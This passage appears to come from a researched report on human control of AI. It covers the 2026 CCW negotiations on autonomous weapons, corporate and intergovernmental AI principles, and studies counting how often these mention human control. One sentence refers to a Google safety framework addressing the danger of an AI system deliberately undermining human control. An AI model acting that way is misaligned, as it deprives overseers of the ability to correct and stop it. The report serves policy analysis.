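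The ICRC therefore wanted the measures kept as a minimum. In an August working paper on the July draft, ICRC (2026) described them as practical guidance for carrying out the requirement. In September, Israel, Canada and others treated the measures as options to choose from depending on context, but the ICRC insisted that states need all of them, even if the details vary. It noted that the measures set no thresholds, such as a maximum area or duration, and reflect what armed forces already do.

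The ICRC asked for two additions to the list. One was a limit on the number of engagements, which the Chair had removed because "scale" already covered it. Norway explained that such a limit would require some kind of reauthorisation after a set number of strikes. The other addition would restrict the weapons to military objectives "by nature". A tank is always such an objective, while a farmhouse becomes a military objective only if the enemy uses it, and may no longer be one by the time a munition arrives. When it published the paper, the ICRC also said that any future treaty should prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly (ICRC, 2026). It has ethical as well as legal reasons for this. ICRC legal adviser Georgia Hinds said in November that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is "not something that you can fix with better technology".

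### What the final report kept and lost

On Thursday 3 September the Chair circulated a revised draft. According to a United Nations transcript of that day, Switzerland, Brazil and Canada spoke of a "landing zone", and France said it could live with the text. When the final day ran late, the Chair suspended the formal meeting and proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic convention that lets a meeting run past midnight and still officially end on the scheduled day. This is why the report, listed as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026), is dated 4 September, while Human Rights Watch says it was adopted in the early hours of 5 September.

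The table compares the December draft with the outcome, as the Chair, Türkiye and Human Rights Watch described it.

| Point | Draft of December 2025 | Final report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Role of people | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment", with a passage on how people exercise them |
| Law to comply with | International law, in particular the law of war | International law applicable in armed conflict |
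| Changes to mission parameters | No significant change by the system without human intervention | A limit remains; Türkiye reads it as allowing autonomous functions within parameters a person has authorised |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | Removed |
| Manufacture and stockpiling of weapons that can't comply | States shall refrain | The Chair deleted the paragraph on 3 September |
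| Design and development | States must take the rules into account at both stages | References removed |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Absent; in the July 2026 draft | Removed |

On 3 September the control package covered paragraphs 34 to 37: the general rule on lawful use, the requirement of control and judgment, the factors of context, and the measures. A day later Türkiye cited the measures as paragraph 36, so the drafters must have merged or dropped an earlier paragraph, most likely the one on context.

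Human Rights Watch called the report "significantly watered down" and blamed states including Russia and the United States for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. Austria complained, without naming anyone, that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. The Chair told delegates that the result was nobody's preferred outcome. These accounts agree that campaigners and states like Austria gave way, since they had wanted to keep most of what was deleted.

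Human Rights Watch's complaint that the text now covers only the law of war may be too strong. By the Chair's description, the text refers to "international law applicable in armed conflict", wording the United States had suggested. Norway thought this meant much the same as the older wording, because it would include human rights law wherever that law applies in war. The loss of the four terms on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability matters more for human control, since a commander can't anticipate the effects of a weapon whose behaviour is unpredictable. The final report still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. This makes up for only part of the loss, because people can understand a weapon well even if it is unreliable.

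Removing design and development from states' duties may matter most in the long run. The United States and Israel had argued that people exercise much of their judgment while designing and testing a weapon, before it is used. If so, a text on control should regulate that stage above all. The final report lets states count design toward human judgment, but Human Rights Watch finds that it no longer mentions design among their duties.

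One gain was an agreed description of the weapons. The December draft covered systems that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator's intervention. The final version also defines the weapons by what they can do, whatever their makers intended. The Chair recorded an understanding on the hardest case: a commander who picks out a particular enemy formation has chosen the targets herself, but if she specifies only a class, such as tanks, and the system decides which tanks to strike, the weapon falls within the description. This resembles the US distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, and it prevents a state from arguing that a person has chosen the target merely by naming a class.

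Türkiye and Austria both joined the consensus on the report, but they disagree about what it obliges states to do. Before the adoption, Türkiye said in a statement recorded in a United Nations transcript that wherever the report uses "must", it only reflects obligations that each state already has. Because Türkiye isn't a party to Additional Protocol I, it reads those sentences more narrowly than Austria does. Türkiye also said the group's work should not become the basis of a binding instrument. The following week, Austria called for the work to be used that way.

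### Votes in New York

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, and no state has a veto. Austria and other governments used this to put pressure on the Geneva talks. In November 2023 the Assembly's First Committee, where all UN members vote on disarmament, approved a first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. A second resolution passed the committee in 2024 by 161 votes to 3 and became Resolution 79/62. It led to informal consultations in New York in May 2025, where In den Bosch explained the Geneva group's work to states that take no part in it.

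The third resolution, in 2025, urged the CCW parties to finish the elements with a view to future negotiations. It received 156 votes in favor and 5 against, including those of the United States and Russia. Russia had also opposed the first two resolutions, but the United States had not. Support rose again in October 2026, when 163 states approved a resolution that, according to the ICRC in A News, calls for the negotiation of an instrument.

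The Assembly votes can overstate support for the Geneva text, because disarmament resolutions don't bind states and a government may vote for talks without caring much what they produce. Human Rights Watch's September count of 76 states is a better measure, because those states explicitly endorsed negotiations on autonomous weapons rules. Of these, 70 were parties to the CCW, about 55 per cent of its 128 parties, a share that would be a majority in the Assembly.

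### The Review Conference, 16 to 21 November 2026

The CCW's parties review the treaty every five years. The experts recommended that the Seventh Review Conference endorse their elements and decide by consensus how to continue. In March, however, In den Bosch had told them that he did not envisage any recommendations (United Nations, 2026). Four days before the conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations. They also wanted to finish within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting.

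About 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026), while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. In September, China had asked only for a mandate acceptable to everyone. Alabama Public Radio's *U.N. talks fall short of hopes for legally binding rules* (2026) reported that Russia held up proceedings on the first day by objecting to the agenda, and that the United States then proposed five years of discussion on optional guidelines. Russian objections to the rules of procedure later forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings. Delegates argued over a few words through Friday night and finished after four on Saturday morning.

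The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thoeni, told reporters that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The verb in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) is "elaborate". Either way, the experts have until 2028 to work out an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. They must do both by consensus, so any government that opposed a treaty in November could block one in 2028.

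The new mandate still goes further than the last, because the group spent three years on "elements" of an instrument and now has to produce the instrument itself. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument remained possible, though the Secretary-General had wanted one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Beatrice Fihn, who founded the legal advocacy group Lex International, described the result as "pushing the can down the road for two more years". A diplomat from a country that favours new law told the Cyprus Mail that it was disappointing "but could have been much worse". The diplomat had a point, since the United States had proposed spending five years on optional guidelines.

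Some observers and former military officials now want states to prepare for talks outside the CCW, as happened with anti-personnel mines in the 1990s. The CCW's parties would agree only to restrict those mines, and a group of governments then wrote the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 separately. The United States, Russia and China have never joined it. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could include and define "meaningful human control", but it would not bind American, Russian or Israeli forces unless those governments joined.

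## General AI principles from 2017: what governments, companies and campaigners wrote

While diplomats in Geneva argued about weapons, other organisations wrote principles for all kinds of AI. These organisations couldn't know which systems their principles would have to cover, so their passages on human control are mostly short and general. Six of the best-known texts come from one campaign group, two companies and three public bodies.

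### Who drafted them

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) is the oldest of these texts. Conference participants drew up its 23 principles in Asilomar, California, early that year. The institute, which campaigns about extreme risks from technology, coordinated the drafting. The signatories are 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced the company's AI principles in June 2018. Bicheno (2025), in *If you don’t like Google’s AI principles… well, it has others*, describes them as an apparent response to a staff revolt over Project Maven, a US defence programme that applied AI to drone footage. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard sets rules for the company's own product teams.

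In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts from universities, companies and civil society, who published their *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. A month later 42 countries adopted the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, after a group of more than 50 experts had done the preparatory work. Governments revised the principles in May 2024. At UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, 24 experts drafted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* and government representatives then negotiated the text. UNESCO's 193 member states adopted it in November 2021, when the United States was not a member.

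None of the six is binding law. The OECD and UNESCO texts have political weight because governments adopted them, but nobody can sue a company for ignoring them. The EU experts only advised the Commission. A company's principles can guide its staff, but the company can rewrite them at any time.

### Choosing whether to delegate

Asilomar's principle 16, headed "Human Control", states that people "should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", in order "to accomplish human-chosen objectives". It gives people control over the decision to delegate and requires nothing of them afterwards. In *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, an article for the institute, Conn (2017) asks whether readers who let a car drive them would also let it choose the destination, for instance if it worked out that they wanted to eat. On the principle's wording, a passenger who agreed to this would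 still have human control even if she couldn't change the destination, because she chose to delegate and the car is serving her objective.

Gizmodo warned that as AI gets better at a task, people become more inclined to delegate it. Someone could delegate nearly everything this way, one convenient step at a time, and still be following the principle. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard argued in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency* (2017) that many actions of advanced AI will be too complex and subtle for people to perceive. If he is right, people can't make an informed choice about delegating, because they won't know what they have handed over. The principle also doesn't specify which humans should choose. When an employer lets software select staff, for example, the applicants have not made that choice. Despite these objections, a resolution introduced in California's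 legislature in 2023, reproduced on LegiScan, includes the principles word for word.

UNESCO's recommendation similarly lets people decide whether to cede control, but they may do so only "in limited contexts" and cannot cede responsibility. States should ensure that it is always possible to attribute responsibility for a system, at any stage of its life, to a person or an existing legal entity. The recommendation goes further than any of the other five texts by stating that "As a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems." A separate passage adds that "final human determination should apply" where a decision may be irreversible, hard to reverse or a matter of life and death. The health chapter says, without the qualifier "as a rule", that people should always take the final decision on diagnosis and treatment.

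The words "as a rule" allow exceptions, but UNESCO names none. Automatic emergency braking in cars is a plausible candidate, since it saves lives by acting before the driver can. Missile defence, the reason attempts at a strict rule failed in Geneva, would be another. UNESCO also doesn't explain what a final determination requires. If software recommends which of two patients should get the last intensive care bed and a doctor confirms the recommendation in five seconds, a person has made the final determination, but European data protection authorities would probably call the doctor's role a token gesture.

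### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The EU experts made "human agency and oversight" the first of their seven requirements for trustworthy AI and described three ways to provide oversight:

- *Human in the loop*: people can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. The experts added that this is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable".
- *Human on the loop*: people can intervene while designing the system, and they monitor it in operation.
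- *Human in command*: people oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decide when and how to use it, or whether to use it at all.

In a hospital that uses software to rank emergency patients, a nurse who can move any patient up or down the list is in the loop. Doctors and engineers who set the ranking criteria and watch the waiting times are on the loop. Managers are in command if they can restrict the software to minor injuries, or scrap it because it keeps putting people who speak little English at the bottom of the list.

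"Human in the loop" and "human on the loop" come from the weapons debate, but their meanings have changed. For Human Rights Watch, a human in the loop has to give a command each time, while for the EU experts that person only has to be able to intervene. The EU experts' human on the loop monitors the system and intervenes at the design stage, and the power to override a decision is something that being "in command" can include. A government and a company may therefore both promise a "human on the loop" and mean different things.

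"In command" is the more original idea. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, had promoted it in 2017. The idea covers effects that nobody could notice by looking at single decisions, such as the pattern in the hospital's queue. It also lets people decide not to use AI, which an operator in or on the loop usually can't do.

The experts also wrote that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more extensive the testing and the stricter the governance it needs. American military policy treats testing as a form of human judgment, while the EU experts treat it as compensation for missing oversight and so are more candid about what people lose. But they do not specify how much testing makes up for an absent operator, so a developer can decide that for itself.

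Some members had wanted firmer limits. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, wrote in *Der Tagesspiegel*, a Berlin newspaper, in April 2019 that he had helped draft "red lines" covering lethal autonomous weapons and AI that people can no longer understand and control, among other things. By his account, industry representatives and others insisted on removing that phrase, and the published guidelines discuss "critical concerns" instead. He was a disappointed participant, but the published text is consistent with his account, calling such uses worrying without ruling them out.

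### Oversight as an engineering task

Only Microsoft turned the principle into instructions for engineers. In its general principles, which Microsoft's *Principles and approach* sets out, oversight exists so that people can be "accountable and in control". The version of the Standard that Microsoft (2022) released in June 2022 has a goal headed "Human oversight and control", which applies to all the company's AI systems. A product team must:

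1. identify the people who will operate, oversee and control the system, and write down their responsibilities;
2. design the screens, alerts and training materials that those people need in order to interpret the system, override or interrupt it, and stay aware of automation bias;
3. define how to measure whether they can do this "in realistic conditions of system use", and what result is good enough for release;
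4. run the test on a near-final version and record the results.

This list is close to Article 14 of the AI Act, which the Commission first proposed in April 2021, but the Standard also requires testing the overseers. None of the other five texts includes such a test for "meaningful" or "appropriate" control. The goal's weakness is that it doesn't forbid releasing a system that misses its release criteria. In that case, the team must consult its reviewers and document a plan for managing the gap "until it can be closed".

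Microsoft has since rewritten the Standard, Lagonsin reported in early September in *Microsoft expands AI oversight in 2026 transparency report* (2026). More than 80 employees from over 30 teams took part, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). In *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), Microsoft explains that AI systems increasingly retain memory, use tools and act for their users, so checking one model or application before release is no longer enough. The new Standard separates developers' duties from deployers'. When Microsoft deploys another company's AI application, the people supervising it need training and "the ability to override or halt system operations". For AI agents, Microsoft describes "approval gates", points at which the software must wait for a person before taking a sensitive or irreversible action.

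Microsoft's own examples suggest how demanding this is in practice. Its human resources advisers review and finalise replies to employees drafted by Copilot, the company's AI assistant, and they now handle 20% more cases. They may be faster because they type less, but they may also be reading less carefully. In Microsoft's own research, people who used generative AI for a task reported doing less critical thinking. An adviser who approves a draft has the authority to change it, but the 20% increase doesn't measure how much thought she gave it.

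Google similarly requires the AI agent in its Chrome browser to get a person's confirmation before it makes a payment, posts on social media or uses login credentials, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). For other actions, a second AI model checks whether each step fits what the user wanted, and can block it. These rules are far more specific than Google's published principles, which don't mention confirmation.

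### From control to oversight

Google put its 2018 commitment on human control under the heading "Be accountable to people". It promised "appropriate opportunities for feedback, relevant explanations, and appeal", and added that its AI "will be subject to appropriate human direction and control". Threatpost read this partly as an answer to fears of robot overlords. *Google's new principles on AI need to be better*, published in The Conversation, objected that Google did not explain who decides what is appropriate, or on what basis.

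In February 2025 Google replaced the seven objectives with three tenets. The new *AI Principles* commit the company to "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align its work with user goals, social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The word "oversight" replaced "direction and control". Google also dropped its promises of explanations and appeal, and its list of uses it had ruled out, which included weapons and surveillance that violates international norms (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

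James Manyika, a senior Google executive, and Demis Hassabis, who heads its AI laboratory DeepMind, explained the revision in Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that other bodies such as the G7 had since published frameworks, and that democracies should lead in a global competition over AI and build AI that "supports national security". These reasons help explain why Google removed the weapons clause, but not why it dropped the promise of an appeal, and they gave no separate reason for that change or for replacing "control". Their post does mention "human control", but in describing Google's separate safety framework for its most capable models, which deals with the danger of a system deliberately undermining that control.

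The two deletions affect each other. Before 2025, the question of how much control people should have over a Google weapon had no practical importance, because Google had promised not to build one. The only words that would now cover people's role in such a weapon are "appropriate human oversight", a looser standard than the one Anthropic later insisted on in its dispute with the Pentagon.

The OECD also changed its wording. In 2019 it asked everyone who develops or operates AI to adopt safeguards "such as capacity for human determination", suited to the context, to protect human rights, fairness and other values. In 2024 it changed this phrase to "capacity for human agency and oversight", partly to address misuse and uses that a system's makers never intended. "Determination" implies that a person decides the outcome, whereas someone exercising oversight may only supervise how the system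 reaches it. The OECD also added a clause on safety, calling for mechanisms to override, repair or safely decommission systems that risk causing undue harm or behave in undesired ways. It explained the revision mainly by the arrival of general-purpose and generative AI.

The OECD's governments weakened the wording on single decisions and strengthened it on whole systems. Under the 2019 text, people who wanted to challenge a result were to get plain information about the factors and logic behind it. The 2024 text still calls for giving them information that lets them challenge it, but calls for plain information about the factors and logic only "where feasible and useful".

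In November 2023 the OECD changed its definition of an AI system. The old definition mentioned "human-defined objectives". The new one covers "explicit or implicit objectives", because a system can acquire objectives from its training data that nobody wrote down. The new definition is more accurate, but it makes the "human-chosen objectives" in the 2017 Asilomar principles look like a goal that people have to work towards, when at the time the phrase could be read as a description of how AI works.

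### How far the texts agree

The table compares what the six texts ask for. Where a text has changed, it gives both versions.

| Text | What people control | Who | When | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar, 2017 | The handover of decisions, and the objectives | "Humans" | Before use | None |
| Google, 2018 | All Google's AI | Not stated | Not stated | "Appropriate" |
| Google, 2025 | Whether AI serves user goals and respects legal principles | Not stated | From design to use | "Appropriate" |
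| Microsoft, 2022 | A system in use | Named operators and overseers | During and after deployment | Release criteria that the team sets |
| Microsoft, 2026, for other companies' AI | A system in use | Trained supervisors | During use | Able to override or halt |
| EU experts, 2019 | A decision, a system or the choice to use it | Operators, designers, managers and public enforcers | Design, use, or before adoption | Depends on use and risk |
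| OECD, 2019 | Outcomes that affect rights and values | "AI actors" provide the means | Throughout the system's life | Appropriate to the context |
| OECD, 2024 | The same, plus harmful systems as a whole | "AI actors" provide the means | Throughout the system's life | Appropriate to the context |
| UNESCO, 2021 | Irreversible and life-and-death decisions; the ceding of control | Individuals and the public | Before ceding control, and at the final decision | "Final human determination" |

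Every text in the table would count as mentioning human control, which several studies have tallied, but the texts differ in what they would require in a particular case. Suppose a bank lets software refuse loans with no person involved, and the bank and its suppliers follow each text in turn. Asilomar's principle is satisfied once the managers have chosen to delegate. UNESCO's requirement that a human make the final decision probably doesn't apply, since the applicant can apply again, but UNESCO does call for her to be able to put her case to an employee who can review and correct the decision. Google's 2018 principles would have offered her an explanation and an appeal, and its 2025 principles offer "feedback mechanisms". Microsoft's 2022 goal gives the bank's staff a tested way to interrupt the software but gives the applicant nothing. The EU experts' guidelines would have the managers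 first ask whether to use the software at all.

An appeal may get a rejected applicant her loan, but the software can go on refusing others like her. A stop button would protect the others but wouldn't reopen her case. Microsoft's engineers can fully meet their design duty and still supply a bank whose supervisors never press the button. The decision whether to use AI comes before all of this and gives nobody a say over particular results afterwards. A bank could have a generous appeals process but no quick way to shut the software off, or the reverse, and claim human control in either case.

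Most of the texts hold people or organisations responsible for what AI does, and none allows them to blame the machine. Several let the amount of control vary with the context. This is reasonable given how much they cover, but it means that two signatories can agree on the principle and disagree about every application. Revisions by the OECD in 2024 and Google in 2025 brought their wording closer to the EU experts' term, "oversight". This is some evidence that the vocabulary is converging, though the OECD's text also includes a power to shut systems down and Google's includes nothing comparable.

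The public has the weakest position in all six texts. The EU experts' "human in command" could be a voter, but in most organisations it will be a manager, and the text doesn't require that manager to consult anyone. UNESCO extends human oversight to "inclusive public oversight, as appropriate", but gives no procedure for it. The Cambridge surveillance ordinance that Green recommended goes further than any of these principles by requiring council approval.

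## How often governments, companies and civil society mention human control

Research teams at Harvard and in Hamburg each found that about seven in ten AI ethics documents from the late 2010s mention human control. Neither team published percentages by sector, but the Hamburg team ranked the sectors on the closely related idea of controllability. Expert bodies mentioned it slightly more often than governments, and companies mentioned it much less. That ranking, based on 40 documents, is the best published answer to which sector mentions human control most.

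Researchers get these figures by content analysis. They collect documents, draw up a list of codes such as "privacy" or "human control", mark which codes each document contains, and count. The results depend on which documents they collect, how they divide the subject into codes and what they count as a mention. Several of the best-known studies have no code for human control.

### Two studies that counted it

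Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center published the better-known count in 2020, the survey of 36 sets of principles that Human Rights Watch used in its case for a weapons treaty. They grouped the principles into eight themes, which *Global AI Ethics Documents* (Schiff, Laas and colleagues, 2022) lists as privacy, accountability, safety and security, transparency and explainability, fairness and non-discrimination, professional responsibility, promotion of human values, and human control of technology.

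The last theme combines three principles:

- people can have a person review an automated decision about them;
- people can opt out of automated decisions;
- people can intervene in what a system does, or keep control of it in some other, often unspecified, way.

Of the 36 documents, 25 (69%) contain at least one of the three principles and so count towards the theme. Human Rights Watch cited 64%, or 23 documents, which is probably the share for the broad third principle alone. If so, only two documents included a right to review or to opt out without also promising control in general terms.

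The first two principles give power to the people a decision affects, and the third can give it to the system's operators, but the theme's total counts all three together. Fjeld and colleagues thought a comparison of sectors would be worthwhile but left it to others.

*Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate* (Rudschies, Schneider and Simon, 2021) compares 40 English-language documents from 2016 to 2019, 14 by public bodies, 14 by expert bodies and 12 by companies. The researchers read each document twice and drew 49 principles from the texts themselves. "Human control and determinism" (presumably meaning determination, people's power to decide) appears in 28 of the documents (70%). Only seven principles appear more often, including transparency, which is in nearly all the documents, and safety and accountability, which are each in 75%.

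The 69% and 70% figures are reassuringly close, but this isn't independent confirmation, because both collections come from the same few years and probably share many documents.

### Companies last, by an unknown margin

Rudschies and colleagues give figures for several related principles, but their table of 15 principles by type of author doesn't include human control. They write that experts propose some principles, including controllability, slightly more often than public bodies do, and that companies show "considerably more reluctance" towards them. They don't explain how controllability relates to "human control and determinism", so applying this ranking to human control means assuming that it is the same for both.

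| Principle | Public bodies (14) | Experts (14) | Companies (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 71% | 93% | 67% |
| Accountability | 79% | 86% | 58% |
| Explainability | 93% | 86% | 50% |
| Intelligibility to the people who use or oversee a system | 64% | 71% | 25% |
| Contestability | 50% | 57% | 8% |

Companies mention responsibility almost as often as public bodies do, but they mention contestability far less often. Accepting responsibility in general terms gives nobody a new power, whereas letting customers contest a decision means they can make the company reopen it. The gap for human control could fall anywhere between these two, depending on whether a document promises control to the company's own staff or to the people affected.

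The published totals set some limits on the gap between companies and other authors. Rudschies and colleagues write that companies mention no principle more often than the other types of author. This isn't literally true, because half of the company documents mention value alignment, the idea that AI should fit human or social values, against 29% of the expert ones. It is true of value alignment if the public and expert documents are combined. If it also holds for human control on that basis, at most eight of the 12 company documents (67%) mention human control, along with 20 of the other 28 (71%). At the other extreme, all 28 public and expert documents could mention it and no company document. The remark about reluctance suggests that the gap is somewhere between these extremes, but the published figures don't allow a more precise estimate.

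Rudschies and colleagues suggest that companies favour principles that the law already requires or that engineers know how to build in. This could explain why 83% of the company documents in the collection mention privacy, but not why only one mentions contestability, since the GDPR, which the EU adopted in 2016, includes a right to contest certain automated decisions. They also suggest that companies hesitate to accept restrictions on their own work, which explains the contestability result better. This would also explain a reluctance about human control, since a person who can overrule the software costs money and slows it down.

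### A larger collection and a different question

*AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021) covered nearly three times as many documents. The team began with 224, removed those that were too broad or too narrow, and kept 112 from 25 countries, published between January 2016 and July 2019. Governments and intergovernmental bodies wrote 54 of them, companies 26 and NGOs 32. Two people coded each document for 25 topics, and the team spent more than 40 hours settling differences in the coding.

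A topic scores 0 if a document omits it, 1 if the document mentions it in passing and 2 if the document discusses it substantively. The average scores show that company texts are narrower.

| | Public | NGO | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics covered, out of 25 | 16.6 | 15.5 | 12 |
| Average score per topic, 0 to 2 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.76 |
| Average length in pages | 39 | 46 | 14 |

When the average excludes topics that a document omits, the three sectors score about the same, between 1.5 and 1.63. Companies therefore cover the topics they include about as fully as the other sectors do, and differ mostly in what they leave out.

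Human control isn't among the topics whose results Schiff and colleagues discuss. The nearest is "consent and autonomy", which they list among the topics that companies emphasise relative to others. But no company document in the Hamburg collection specifically mentions autonomy. The two findings can be reconciled, partly because Schiff and colleagues compare the order of priorities within each sector, so a topic can rank fairly high for companies even if governments discuss it more. The word "consent" probably matters too, because a company can address "consent and autonomy" by asking customers before collecting their data, without promising anyone control over what the software decides.

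The topic is therefore a poor substitute for human control. Using it as one would suggest that companies care more about control than about most other things, which is roughly the opposite of what the Hamburg team reports.

### Human control under other headings

Other studies don't list human control as a principle because the researchers counted it under another heading or because too few documents mentioned it. Rudschies and colleagues compared their results with four earlier reviews, and only Fjeld's named human control as a core principle. Thilo Hagendorff, for example, named privacy, fairness and accountability as minimum requirements because at least 90% of his documents mentioned them, so a principle found in 70% would have been left out.

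Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena published the most cited of these studies in 2019. They sorted 84 documents under 11 principles, none of which is human control. The nearest is "freedom and autonomy", which includes consent, choice and self-determination and appears in 34 documents, or 40%. They noticed that different types of author sometimes interpreted the same principle differently, but they did not compare how often each sector mentions human control.

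In 2023 Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues published a much larger review, of 200 documents, but human control isn't one of its 17 principles either. A passage about it would most likely go under "human-centeredness/alignment" or under a heading that combines freedom and autonomy with democratic values and technological sovereignty. The second heading could cover both a patient's right to refuse an automated diagnosis and a country's wish to build its own chips, so we would learn little about human control even from a complete count of that category.

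The choice of coding scheme changes the result. Suppose a company writes, "A trained supervisor can stop the system at any time." A coder using Fjeld's eight themes would mark this as human control of technology, because a person can intervene. Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls's 2019 paper, which covers six documents, uses five principles: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability. One coder using this list might mark the sentence as autonomy, because a person keeps the power to decide, while another might mark it as non-maleficence, because the supervisor is there to prevent accidents.

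Suppose a collection has ten documents. Six contain the supervisor sentence, two others promise to respect customers' autonomy in choosing what data to share, and the last two contain neither.

- Under Fjeld's scheme, human control appears in six documents, or 60%.
- Under the five principles, if coders file the supervisor under autonomy, autonomy appears in eight documents, or 80%.
- If they file the supervisor under non-maleficence, autonomy appears in two documents, or 20%.

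All the figures are correct and come from the same documents, but only the first is the share of documents that give someone control over the system.

Rudschies and colleagues coded human control and autonomy separately in the same 40 texts, and found human control in 70% and autonomy in 35%. Using autonomy as a stand-in would halve the figure for human control. It would also create an apparent 50-point gap between sectors, whatever the documents say about control, because half of the public and expert documents mention autonomy and no company documents do.

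### Company guidelines compared with UNESCO's text

In *Evaluation of Document Similarity between Corporate AI Ethics Guideline and UNESCO’s AI*, a working paper from the University of Tokyo, Suzuki (2023) used a language model instead of hand coding to compare corporate AI guidelines with UNESCO's 2021 recommendation. Between December 2022 and April 2023, Suzuki collected the guidelines of 49 companies taken from five published rankings of leading technology firms. The model scored each guideline from 0 to 1 on how similar in meaning it was to each of the recommendation's ten principles.

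"Human oversight and determination" came seventh of the ten principles, with an average score of 0.63, just below the overall mean of 0.64. Privacy came first with 0.70 and sustainability last with 0.56. Human oversight ranked seventh or lower for 28 of the 49 companies. A score of 0.63 doesn't mean that 63% of companies mention human oversight, or that a typical company meets 63% of what UNESCO asks.

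Human oversight's rank is also less informative than it seems, because its score is only 0.014 below the mean, about a seventh of the typical variation between companies. Suzuki found that a company whose text resembles one UNESCO principle tends to resemble all of them, with an average correlation of 0.87. The scores therefore seem to reflect mainly how much a document sounds like an AI ethics text in general. Fairness scored 0.626, slightly below human oversight, although the hand-coded studies found fairness in most company documents.

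Suzuki argues that his method is about as effective as manual coding, because both find that companies stress privacy and neglect sustainability. This argument is convincing for the top and bottom of the ranking. In the middle, where human oversight ranks, the differences are too small to support a conclusion. He covers only companies, so he can't show whether governments would score higher.

The table sets the studies side by side.

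| Study | Collection | Nearest category | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 sets of principles | Human control of technology | 69%, no split by sector |
| Rudschies and colleagues | 40 documents, 2016 to 2019 | Human control and determinism | 70%; companies most reluctant on controllability |
| Schiff and colleagues | 112 documents, 2016 to mid-2019 | Consent and autonomy | A relatively high priority for companies |
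| Jobin and colleagues | 84 documents | Freedom and autonomy | 40%, no split by sector |
| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 documents | Human-centeredness; autonomy | No separate figure for human control |
| Suzuki | 49 company guidelines, 2022 to 2023 | Human oversight and determination | Similarity of 0.63, companies only |

### Who counts as civil society

None of these studies counts campaign groups separately. Schiff and colleagues' NGO category includes advocacy organisations, but also professional associations, universities, conferences and the Partnership on AI, in which companies and charities work together. The Hamburg team reports that experts mention controllability most, but its "expert" category is also mixed, so the result might be due to campaigners, professors or engineers' associations.

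Some documents could reasonably go in more than one group. A coder might class the EU experts' *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* as public because of who commissioned them, or as expert because of who wrote them. Schiff and colleagues assign a joint document to the organisation named first. When they checked, moving a few organisations between sectors didn't meaningfully change their main results. That check is less reassuring for the Hamburg collection, which is much smaller.

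The exclusion of weapons is a more serious gap for this subject. Schiff and colleagues left out documents about a single technology, giving military robots as an example. That rule excludes the papers of Article 36 and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which deal with human control more thoroughly than almost any other civil society text. The rule is sensible for a study of general AI ethics, but it means the count probably understates how much civil society has written about human control, because it omits the organisations that made such control a political demand.

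### English texts, short texts and small numbers

Rudschies and colleagues read only documents in English and say the Global South is "highly underrepresented" in their sample. They attribute this partly to the language rule and partly to Western authors dominating the debate. Schiff and colleagues accepted translations, but most of their 25 countries are rich or powerful. A Council of Europe (2020) study found that organisations in Europe, North America and Asia were producing most of the non-binding texts on AI. An English-only rule is therefore likely to miss Asian documents in particular, since many exist but not all have an English version. Translating everything would probably add fewer documents from Africa and Latin America, because the study found that fewer organisations there had written them.

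Document length also affects the sector comparison. A 14-page company text has less room for a sentence on human control than a 39-page government strategy, so companies may come last partly because they write less. Dividing topics by pages gives companies about 0.9 topics per page, governments 0.4 and NGOs 0.3. This calculation is crude, because a long report can cover one subject over many pages, but it shows that counting per document favours whoever writes the longest documents. However, companies decide how long their own texts are, and promising human control takes only one sentence.

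The sectors are also small, so in the Hamburg sample one document is worth eight percentage points for companies and seven for public bodies. Experts lead public bodies on contestability by 57% to 50%, or eight documents to seven. Their slight lead on controllability could easily come from one or two texts. A statistical margin of error wouldn't mean much, because the researchers picked documents they judged relevant rather than drawing them at random. The large gaps are much less likely to depend on the choice of a few documents. For example, contestability appears in one of the 12 company documents and 15 of the other 28.

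### A mention is not a commitment

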